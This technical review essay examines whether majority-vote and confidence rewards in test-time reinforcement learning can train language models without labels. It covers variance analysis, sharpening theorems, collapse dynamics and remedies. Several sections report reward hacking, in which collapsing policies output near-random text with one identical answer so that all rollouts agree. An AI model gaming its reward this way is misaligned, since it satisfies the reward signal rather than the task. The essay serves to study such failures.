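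There is also good evidence that a reward must separate likely outputs, but this is not enough, since a reward with high variance can still favor worse outputs.

Using the policy's own outputs is easy to confuse with using its own judgments of them. A majority vote scores only on-policy outputs, so it never has to score unfamiliar text as a learned reward model does. In the Pythia experiments, the reward model with the highest variance was trained entirely on the policy's own outputs, but it learned from ArmoRM's labels, which supplied outside information about which outputs were good. A majority vote lacks that information, so the result is not direct evidence for self-generated rewards.

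Updating may also be an advantage, because a better policy produces better votes, but theorems that assume a fixed scoring rule cannot show it.

### How well a vote separates the policy's outputs

The theory does allow an exact comparison between the variance of a majority-vote reward and that of an answer key. Let $p$ be the policy's pass rate on a question, meaning the probability that one response is correct, and let $s$ be the probability of the policy's most common, or modal, answer. With enough responses, the vote always picks the modal answer. Both rewards are then either 0 or 1, and the variance of such a reward is the probability of a 1 times the probability of a 0:

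$$\mathrm{Var}[r_{\text{vote}}]=s(1-s),\qquad \mathrm{Var}[r_{\text{truth}}]=p(1-p)$$

If the modal answer is correct, $s=p$ and the variances are equal. If it is wrong, the difference between them is

$$s(1-s)-p(1-p)=(s-p)(1-s-p)$$

The first factor is the modal answer's lead over the correct one, and the second is the share of all remaining answers. Neither can be negative, so a vote over many responses never has less variance than the answer key. Some invented cases show how much more it can have:

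| Modal answer | $s$ | $p$ | Variance of the vote reward | Variance of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| Wrong | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.020 |
| Wrong | 0.17 | 0 | 0.141 | 0 |

The vote has a large advantage by this measure in the last two rows, which resemble hard AIME problems. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, about half of all groups of 32 responses contain no correct answer, so the answer key provides no signal for those groups, while a vote nearly always provides one.

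In this formula, the vote's reward has more variance than the true reward only when $s$ and $p$ differ, which means that the most common answer is wrong. A reward that is less accurate than the truth but has more variance seems to fit the argument, but on those questions the vote gives every correct response a reward of 0, so the stronger signal pushes the policy towards a mistake.

### When the vote is right, it is the answer key

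If the vote picks the correct answer, each response gets the same reward as it would from the answer key. GRPO then computes the same advantages and makes the same update, so the policy's own estimate can't guide learning better than the answer key on that question.

How many responses this takes depends on how clearly the policy prefers one answer. Wang and colleagues analyse questions with two possible answers and an odd number $m$ of responses. The probability that the vote differs from the policy's true modal answer is at most

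$$\exp\!\big(-2m\,(p-\tfrac12)^2\big)$$

With 65 responses, the vote is wrong at most 0.6 per cent of the time if the pass rate is 70 per cent, and at most 27 per cent of the time if it is 60 per cent. Adding responses reduces this error very quickly. But if the pass rate is 30 per cent, the same formula guarantees that the vote is wrong at least 99.4 per cent of the time, and adding responses makes an error even more likely. The policy cannot detect the problem from its own answers, because a large majority looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

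Any advantage over training on the true answers must therefore start with questions where the vote is wrong. On questions so hard that the policy never succeeds, the true answers give no signal, but a wrong vote may still teach useful habits, such as finishing a response with a clear answer. These habits could help on other questions, because a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. The shorter responses on MATH-500 suggest that TTRL does teach such habits, though the true answers would teach them too wherever the policy sometimes succeeds. Zuo and colleagues offer another reason a policy can learn from wrong votes, which is that most wrong responses also differ from the wrong label and so correctly get a reward of 0. That would explain why wrong votes do less damage than expected, but not how they could beat true labels, which give those responses 0 as well.

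### The missing premise

The theorems are consistent with the claim that a policy's own estimates guide learning better, but they do not prove it. For example, a reward of 1 for the policy's *second* most common answer would also depend only on the policy's own outputs and change as they change. If the policy gives the right answer half the time and its most common wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, this reward has a variance of 0.21, nearly as high as the 0.25 of the majority-vote reward. It satisfies every premise of the argument, yet it would train the policy towards a wrong answer on every question where the majority vote is correct.

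A majority vote is better than this only because the most common answer is more likely to be correct. The argument therefore depends on accuracy, which it began by playing down. Wang and colleagues make this dependence explicit in a bound on how badly a policy trained on votes can do. One term is the share of questions whose most common answer is wrong, and adding more questions or responses does not reduce it.

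How often this happens depends on the task. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority. Du and colleagues object that a vote discards much of the information in the policy's responses. In their example, a wrong answer gets seven votes and the correct one gets four, and the four correct responses count for nothing. They also prove that a vote can't carry more information about the true reward than the responses do, but this result is weak because it holds for any score computed from the responses.

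Their alternative gives each answer a reward that grows with its share of the responses and with the policy's certainty while writing them, plus a bonus for uncommon answers that the policy wrote with high certainty. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it reached 19.8 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 per cent for ordinary TTRL, and it also did better on the other four benchmarks. So the policy's responses seem to contain useful information that a simple vote doesn't use. Like the vote, however, the method assumes that more probable answers are more likely to be correct.

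### Compared with what?

Zuo and colleagues make their claim after a remark about reward models, but they did not test TTRL against one. They mainly compared it with the untrained policy and with training on the true answers. An appendix also lists models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on labelled data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with TTRL averaged 65.0 on the three mathematics benchmarks, while the best 7-billion-parameter model on that list averaged 62.0. They acknowledge that this comparison seems unfair, since only the TTRL model was trained on the test questions.

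All the benchmarks used have short answers that a program can compare, so the obvious external reward is an answer key. This made a comparison with a reward model less pressing, because learned reward models matter mostly for open-ended requests, where there are no short answers to count in a majority vote.

There is still a good case that a vote can beat a learned reward model on questions with short answers. If a policy answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, a vote over 64 responses will almost certainly pick the correct answer. The rewards then match correctness exactly, with a variance of 0.24, even though the policy is usually wrong, and no reward model could rank its responses better. If the policy instead gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 20 per cent of the time, the vote will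 almost certainly pick the wrong one. It then never scores a correct response above an incorrect one, and even a mediocre reward model would do better.

For any one question, the vote ranks either all pairs of correct and incorrect responses properly or none of them, while a learned reward model usually ranks only some properly. Which signal trains the policy better over a whole set of questions depends mainly on how often the policy's most common answer is right and how much harm the wrong votes do.

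## The case that self-generated rewards only sharpen what the model already prefers

The main argument against expecting much more from such rewards comes from a project led by Yuxin Zuo, who is also the lead author of TTRL. In an ICLR 2026 paper, He et al. argue that votes and confidence scores only amplify the policy's existing preferences, so TTRL's reward works well only when the policy already leans towards the right answers.

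### What sharpening can do

A model that learns only from its own outputs cannot gain new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* why such training can still help. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every model.

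Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A has six equally likely continuations, and B has only one. Picking the most likely token at each step produces a response that starts with A and has a probability of 0.1, even though the response that starts with B has a probability of 0.4.

Sharpening is any process that moves probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward. Huang and colleagues mostly study the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of a response's probability under the starting model. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for this reward is

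$$\pi_\beta(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.5$, for example, training cubes every probability and rescales the results, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

This improves the answers only if the probable responses are also the good ones. To test how often this is true, the researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, using seven models and six tasks, and kept the most probable. These responses were often better than those produced by picking the most likely token at each step. On maths problems, the correct responses of the model Phi-3.5-Mini were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones.

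Sharpening also takes more samples when the model rarely writes the response it needs to favour. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^\star|x)$, where $y^\star$ is the most probable response. If that response has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, the coefficient is 100, and the model needs about 100 samples to produce it once. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples grows in proportion to this coefficient for any method that can only sample responses and look up their probabilities. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid this growth.

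### The update under a majority vote

He and colleagues apply similar reasoning to TTRL's reward. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that best balances reward against movement multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Under a majority vote, $r$ is 1 only for outputs with the majority answer, so only they gain. If $p$ is their total probability, it becomes

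$$p_{\mathrm{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each update therefore multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. The next table follows an invented question on which the policy gives its most common answer, a wrong one, 17 per cent of the time and the right answer 10 per cent of the time, with $\beta=1$:

| Updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 10.0% |
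| 1 | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 0.4% |

After five updates the policy is almost certain of an answer that it originally gave about one time in six.

A real gradient step covers only part of this distance, so training takes longer. The calculation also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy. If the penalty were measured from the starting policy instead, $\beta=1$ would allow only one multiplication in total, and the majority answer's probability would stop at 35.8 per cent. This makes little difference when the penalty is weak. At DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04, one multiplication is already by a factor of about 72 billion. He and colleagues use no KL penalty in their default experiments.

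Their theorem follows the process to its end. It assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update makes progress. Then $p$ converges to 1, and the policy converges to

$$\pi_\infty(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\sum_{y'\in M}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}\quad\text{for } y\in M,\qquad \pi_\infty(y|x)=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

where $M$ is the set of outputs that give the initial majority answer. Within $M$, the relative probabilities stay as they were, so a lucky guess keeps its share alongside a careful derivation. If every update reaches its optimum, the remaining gap $1-p$ eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ each time, which is 0.37 in the example.

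As stated, the second assumption requires only that $p$ rise with every update, so $p$ could still level off at 0.6. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum.

The theory of confidence rewards is less complete. He et al. sketch a proof for rewards that rise with an output's probability, where each update widens the gap between more and less probable outputs. This argument does not cover self-certainty, which can score an improbable output as highly as a probable one. *No Free Lunch* proves that self-certainty still lowers a tabular policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability.

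### A guarantee about self-consistency

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that seems more hopeful in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that a single round of self-rewarding can fail if the policy starts out badly, and argue that repeated rounds overcome this. In each round, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the current policy gives it. They measure the quality of the starting policy with $\kappa_0$, which is the coverage coefficient of Huang and colleagues under another name. A high $\kappa_0$ means that the policy gives even its most likely response a low probability.

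After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the policy is still unsure:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^\star|x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=\frac{1}{\sqrt c},\qquad B_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $y_T^\star$ is the final policy's most probable response, $\gamma$ is the smallest lead a top response has over the runner-up during training, and $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives its top response on any prompt in any round. Fu and colleagues conclude that the starting point stops mattering because the term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows.

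The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. A policy that gave the same answer to every question with complete certainty would satisfy the guarantee perfectly. In this theory, a poor starting policy is one that is unsure, not one that is mistaken, so the result agrees with the theorem of He and colleagues that such training makes a policy certain. The result doesn't cover the method of Yuan and colleagues, in which the policy grades responses in words.

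Even as a statement about certainty, the bound depends on the starting policy more than it appears to. The constant $c$ includes the first round, so $1/\sqrt c$ is always at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$. If the starting policy gives its top response a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is 10 and $1/\sqrt c$ is at least 10. Further rounds can therefore reduce the bound by at most half, no matter how many there are. They may help much more than that in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

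### Majorities that change

The theorem of He and colleagues depends mostly on its first assumption, that the majority answer never changes. If that holds and the answer's probability rises to 1, the policy must end on its initial majority answer. They tested the assumption by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step, and the majority answer never changed. On one problem, its share rose from 13 per cent to 91 per cent in 20 steps and to 99.8 per cent in 50.

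In ordinary training, however, their experiments use eight rollouts by default, and a vote that small often picks an answer other than the policy's most likely one. If a policy gives one answer 40 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, the second gets more votes than the first in about 29 per cent of groups of eight. Ordinary training also covers many problems at once, and an update for one problem changes the policy's answers to others.

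A result in an appendix to the same paper implies that the theorem does not hold on every question. The appendix compares the accuracy of single responses after TTRL with that of the starting policy's majority vote over 1,024 responses. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 48.9 per cent after training, against 37.3 for its starting vote, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.1 against 50.8. (The text gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the scores after training match those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.) Under the theorem, single-response accuracy could not exceed the starting vote's, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions.

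He et al. take this result as evidence that TTRL lets a policy solve a broader range of problems. This seems to conflict with their main claim that such rewards only amplify what the policy already prefers. The two claims are consistent if "what the policy prefers" includes its general habits of reasoning as well as its answer to each question. Strengthening a sound method on one question can then correct a wrong answer to another without adding outside knowledge.

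The theorem does not explain collapse either. If every question kept its initial majority answer, the policy's final accuracy would equal that of its initial majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single response. Accuracy can fall well below its starting level only if some majority answers change from right to wrong.

### Early gains and later decline

Accuracy often falls during long training runs on self-generated rewards. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first the policy matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

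He and colleagues tried different temperatures, batch settings, KL penalties and numbers of rollouts, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Reusing each batch of rollouts for many small updates caused collapse within 20 steps. Voting over more rollouts also made training collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole pass through the problems with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the policy's favourite answer more reliably, and they suggest that this strengthens the push towards that answer. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

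Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had seen the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On training sets of 12,000 and 919 problems, training on majority votes reached about the same peak accuracy on new problems as training on true answers. On the DAPO training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell. The collapsed policy wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem, which earned the maximum reward because all rollouts agreed.

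The early gains can also be less impressive than they look. The experiments in *No Free Lunch* used three confidence rewards, self-certainty and two based on entropy, on 7,500 maths problems. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then declined, in the end below its starting level. A breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH-500 shows what had improved:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers | Wrong format in total |
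|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 2 |

The score rose by 28 problems in the first 20 steps only because the policy learned to present its answers in the required form. It found two fewer right answers than before. (The paper gives 235 right answers at step 40, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong.) The researchers link the later decline to less frequent use of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The frequency of such words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell by more than a third over 80 steps.

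Different rewards also fail in different ways. He and colleagues compared five on the same policy and problems:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the problems.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response one of 0.00003.
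- Two entropy-based rewards, which average over tokens, led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average.

Short answers and repetition come more from the reward formulas than from the policy's estimates of which mathematical answers are correct. Dividing the reward by answer length would probably prevent the short answers, as He and colleagues note. Self-certainty was also a partial exception to their claim that training always collapses, because it stayed stable regardless of the number of rollouts, though it hardly improved the policy.

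### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

Training on a single problem comes closest to the theorem. He et al. trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH-500, one problem per copy, and rewarded the average log-probability of each response's tokens. The policy's most direct answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the policy became more confident, whether it was right or wrong. The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

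When the reward came from majority votes, training for 600 steps with 32 problems per step remained stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on sets of 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384. Both results held for the sets of 32 and 512 in three repetitions with different random seeds. The policy trained on 512 problems also moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

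These figures are hard to explain by sharpening on individual problems. Training collapsed on the largest set, even though each problem came up only about once and the policy could not repeatedly reinforce the same majority answer. It did not collapse on the smallest set, where each problem came up 600 times, leaving ample room for such reinforcement.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small sets of problems are safe because all rollouts for each problem soon agree, after which training has no further effect. With a large set, the policy keeps meeting problems on which its answers differ, and the easiest way to raise its reward is then to adopt a habit that makes its answers agree on all problems, such as always giving the same answer.

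Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this idea into a mathematical model. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The policy's preference on problem $i$ is $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is a bias shared by all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. A positive $z_i$ favours "yes", with probability $p_i=1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. With votes among three rollouts, the preferences change on average at the rate

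$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},\qquad F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\overline F$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem towards its own favourite answer. It weakens as $N$ grows, because each problem then gets a smaller share of the training. The second moves all problems in the same direction, and its strength does not depend on $N$.

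If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", their leanings average to zero and each problem sharpens independently. But a slight shared tilt towards "yes" strengthens the push from the problems that already lean that way and weakens the push from the others. The tilt therefore grows while the policy is fairly undecided, with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks once the probabilities move outside that range. With more problems, sharpening takes longer, so the tilt has more time to dominate.

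The number of problems at which this happens is roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]}$$

where $a$ is the typical starting preference, $F^\star\approx0.096$ is the largest possible value of $F$, and Ding obtained the 2.6 from simulations. If the policy favours one answer with a probability of 0.62 on each problem ($a=0.5$), an invented $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives a threshold of about 500 problems, and 0.2 gives about 125. A less certain policy has a lower threshold.

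In a small Transformer trained without labels, removing the shared direction prevented collapse completely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least at this scale. Calculations from the network's initial state ranked runs by their risk of collapse, but as yes-or-no predictions they were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Ding also found that problems can protect one another when sharpening on one carries over to similar ones, so more data does not always make training less stable.

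### Which policies last longest

The starting policy matters as much as the training set. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on DAPO-17k with rewards from majority votes, its reward accuracy fell almost to zero within 200 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen model of the same size, stayed above 80 per cent throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, and a version with further supervised training improved at first but later collapsed. Size did not help, since Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable longer than Qwen3-4B.

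*No Free Lunch* reports that base models, which start with high entropy, improved considerably early in training, while instruction-tuned models hardly improved. Among blends of a base model's weights with those of its instruction-tuned version, the ones closest to the base model gained the most. This fits the finding that much of the early gain is better formatting, which an instruction-tuned model has already learned. Performance usually declined later, but Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout training, probably because it started with much more mathematical knowledge. High entropy leaves room for quick gains but does not prevent collapse. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the base models had more entropy and collapsed sooner.

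He and colleagues turn these differences into a test of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They train the model on majority votes and record the collapse step, when reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent. By then, nearly every rollout gives the majority answer, which is almost always wrong. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more from training on true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between a model's success rates with 256 attempts and with one. Finding it took less than a fifth of the tokens generated in the full training runs.

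The correlation comes from only seven models. With the fastest settings, three collapsed by step 22 and four lasted beyond step 110, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. The researchers also describe the test as needing no true answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the votes with those answers.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

If the starting policy sets the limit, adjusting the reward should not remove it. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues disagree in *Two is better than one*. They blame the collapse on using a single internal reward and propose combining several in a method they call "collapse-free". By contrast, He and colleagues see more promise in rewards that check an answer, including checks by the policy itself.

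Shafayat and colleagues found simpler remedies. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so about 170 labelled problems, 1 per cent of DAPO, were enough to show when to stop. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems. Over three passes, or roughly 1,100 steps, the policy showed no reward hacking and became about as accurate as one trained on the true answers to the whole set. Choosing the problems on which the policy's answers agreed most, which needs no labels, worked as well as choosing by its true success rate. The policy's majority answer is also most likely to be right on those problems, so the result supports the view that these rewards depend on what the policy already knows. But it also shows that choosing problems better can delay collapse well beyond the point where it happens on the full set.

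## Does a wrong majority vote still teach?

Training only on easy problems keeps most votes right, but TTRL's best-known result came from hard problems on which most votes were wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its majority vote was right on only 37 per cent of the problems, yet the model's accuracy more than tripled. Zuo and colleagues attribute much of this to a "lucky hit". A rollout gets a reward of 0 whenever its answer differs from the label. Even when the label is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it, so they correctly get 0.

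Suppose eight rollouts answer 17 × 6 with 112, 112, 112, 102, 92, 96, 107 and 118. The vote picks 112, so three rollouts wrongly get a 1 and the correct answer, 102, wrongly gets a 0. The other four correctly get a 0. Label accuracy on this question is zero, but reward accuracy is 50 per cent. On AIME 2024, reward accuracy started at 92 per cent and stayed above 75 per cent throughout training, although label accuracy rarely passed 50 per cent.

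When the vote is wrong, reward accuracy on a question is $1-s-p$, where $s$ is the share of rollouts that give the voted answer and $p$ is the share that give the correct one. Accuracy is therefore highest when the policy's answers vary widely and are rarely correct. Zuo and colleagues accept the odd consequence that a weaker policy can receive more accurate rewards. But the policy would learn nothing from a rule that gave every rollout a 0, even though that rule would have higher reward accuracy on such a question.

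### A reward that is 93 per cent accurate and does harm

Take an invented question on which the policy gives the correct answer 2 per cent of the time and its most common wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. The other 93 per cent of its answers are wrong in many different ways. The last column shows the effect of one full update of the kind used in the convergence theorem of He and colleagues, with a KL penalty of strength 1:

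| Answer | Probability | Vote reward | True reward | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 0 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Most common wrong answer | 5% | 1 | 0 | 12.5% |
| All other wrong answers | 93% | 0 | 0 | 85.6% |

The two rewards agree on 93 per cent of rollouts, yet the correct answer loses probability. The covariance between the rewards, which measures whether they rise and fall together, already shows this:

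$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{vote}},r_{\text{true}})=\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{vote}}\,r_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{vote}}]\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}]=0-0.05\times0.02=-0.001$$

Covariance is the right quantity here because it equals the initial rate at which such an update changes the expected true reward. If the update multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, then

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[r_{\text{true}}]\Big|_{\eta=0}=\mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{vote}},r_{\text{true}})$$

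The 93 per cent of rewards that match are all zeros. Subtracting the average turns each into the same small penalty of −0.05, which the correct answer also receives. The wrong answers lose probability, as they should, but all of it goes to another wrong answer. Learning on this question depends on whether the reward separates the correct answer from the rest in the right direction, which the number of rollouts with matching rewards doesn't measure.

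Research on faulty verifiers has reached the same conclusion. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The outcome depends on Youden's index, which is the share of correct rollouts the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. If the index is positive, errors mostly just slow learning, but if it is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such errors, explains that subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant effect of false acceptances and leaves a signal scaled by the same index.

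The covariance is the index times $p(1-p)$. In the example, the vote accepts none of the correct rollouts and 5.1 per cent of the incorrect ones, so the index is −0.051.

The lucky hit still explains why wrong votes often do little damage. With a wrong vote the covariance is $-sp$, which is −0.001 when $s$ is 5 per cent and $p$ is 2 per cent, but −0.15 when they are 50 and 30 per cent. A correct vote on a question with a pass rate of 30 per cent gives a covariance of +0.21, enough to offset 210 questions like the one in the table. If lessons carry over between questions, a few correct votes could therefore outweigh many wrong ones. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, also locate the danger in systematic mistakes that concentrate most of the votes on one wrong answer.

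### Gains from problems with wrong votes

The strongest evidence that wrong votes can teach comes from an experiment in which almost all the votes were wrong. He et al. sampled 64 responses to each problem in DAPO-17k and found problems on which more than 40 per cent of the responses agreed on a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 of these, with new votes among eight rollouts. At a few early steps, one or two of the votes were right. After 100 steps none were, and the policy was becoming steadily more certain of its wrong answers. Even so, its accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and training did not collapse.

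Lucky hits cannot account for much of this, because most of the rewards the policy learned from were wrong. Over 40 per cent of responses to these problems give the same wrong answer, so reward accuracy starts below 60 per cent and falls towards zero as the rollouts come to agree.

In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained the same model with a confidence reward instead of a vote. They chose six MATH-500 problems on which the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each for 100 epochs. All six copies went from wrong to right on two problems they had never trained on, when tested by always picking the most likely next token.

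Those two test problems were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the policy trained on them directly, so they were not a random sample, and the policy was probably close to solving them already. The experiment shows that training on a wrong answer can lead the policy to a right answer on another problem, but two problems are too few to show how often this happens or how often training turns a right answer wrong instead.

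There are several possible explanations for such gains:

- **Format.** The policy may learn to finish its response and present one clear answer, which a wrong label rewards as well as a right one. This is especially plausible for a base model such as this one, which has had no training in following instructions.
- **Concentration.** Training may make the policy favour its own best guess on every question. This raises accuracy wherever the best guess is right, and it is the explanation that He and colleagues prefer for the two unseen problems.
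- **Reasoning.** A response with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps, and the reward makes those steps more likely too.

He and colleagues also suggest that small training sets cause only local changes. After 600 steps on 32 ordinary problems, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.057. That would explain why training did little damage, but it doesn't explain the gains.

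Better measurements could separate these explanations. If the gain comes from format, a grader that ignores presentation should find about as many right answers after training as before, and a model that already formats its answers well should gain little. If the gain comes from concentration, sampling the untrained policy at a lower temperature should produce a similar improvement, and training should not make the majority vote more accurate on unseen problems. If the vote does become more accurate after correcting for format, that would suggest better reasoning. Training on random rewards would show how much of the gain needs no information from the vote.

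The lucky hit implies that a model should learn more from problems where its wrong answers are scattered than from problems where one wrong answer dominates. Comparing two sets of 32 problems that differ only in this respect would test the prediction.

### How the correct answer disappears

The covariance of −0.001 assumes the vote always picks the policy's most common answer, but with 64 rollouts it often would not. If the other wrong answers almost never repeat, the correct answer wins about one vote in seven by chance, and each of those votes strongly reinforces it. On average the correct answer might hold steady or even gain a little at first, but the most common wrong answer gains much faster and before long wins nearly every vote.

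Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, observed a similar change in real training. The "extinction window" is the early period when the correct answer is still common enough to win the vote. The researchers tracked the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1 per cent of the samples while votes were flipping often, but only 3.3 per cent once the flipping had stopped. Problems that had settled on a wrong answer rarely recovered.

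Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5 per cent of problems were solvable from the start and remained so. The policy learned 0.7 per cent and got worse on 21.6 per cent, which Lin and colleagues present as a 31 to 1 ratio of degraded to learned problems. The comparison is lopsided, though, because a problem must go from unsolved to solved to count as "learned", while a drop in accuracy is enough for it to count as "degraded". Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9 to 89.1 per cent, yet only 0.4 per cent of the problems counted as learned.

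The damage also varies between models. On MATH-500, 53.8 per cent of problems got worse for the Llama model, 13.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's average accuracy still rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent, so the losses were not visible in the average.

The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate as a warning that needs no labels. While votes on a problem keep flipping, it shrinks the rewards and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested problem has settled, it skips some of the updates on that problem. Compared with TTRL, TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 42.3 to 45.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 24.1 to 29.2 per cent for the Llama model. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the Qwen model scored 24.1 per cent instead of 15.6, a difference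 of two or three problems out of 30. For the Llama model, the share of degraded problems fell from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent.

### More samples cannot correct a biased majority

A majority vote can be wrong because there were too few rollouts or because the policy favours a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues separate these two causes, and their bound for questions with two possible answers shows that extra rollouts fix only the first. When the policy favours the wrong answer, the vote can be right only by chance, and more rollouts make that less likely. At a pass rate of 40 per cent, the bound limits the chance of a correct vote to at most 73 per cent with 16 rollouts, 28 per cent with 64 and 0.6 per cent with 256.

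For questions with $K$ possible answers, *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a similar bound that applies only when the correct answer is the most common one:

$$\Pr[\text{wrong vote}]\le(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts and $\Delta$ is the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. With 20 possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, about 300 rollouts guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent, while a lead of 3 points requires about 13,000. The bound is loose, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but it shows why votes are fragile on questions with scattered answers, which are also the questions where reward accuracy looks best.

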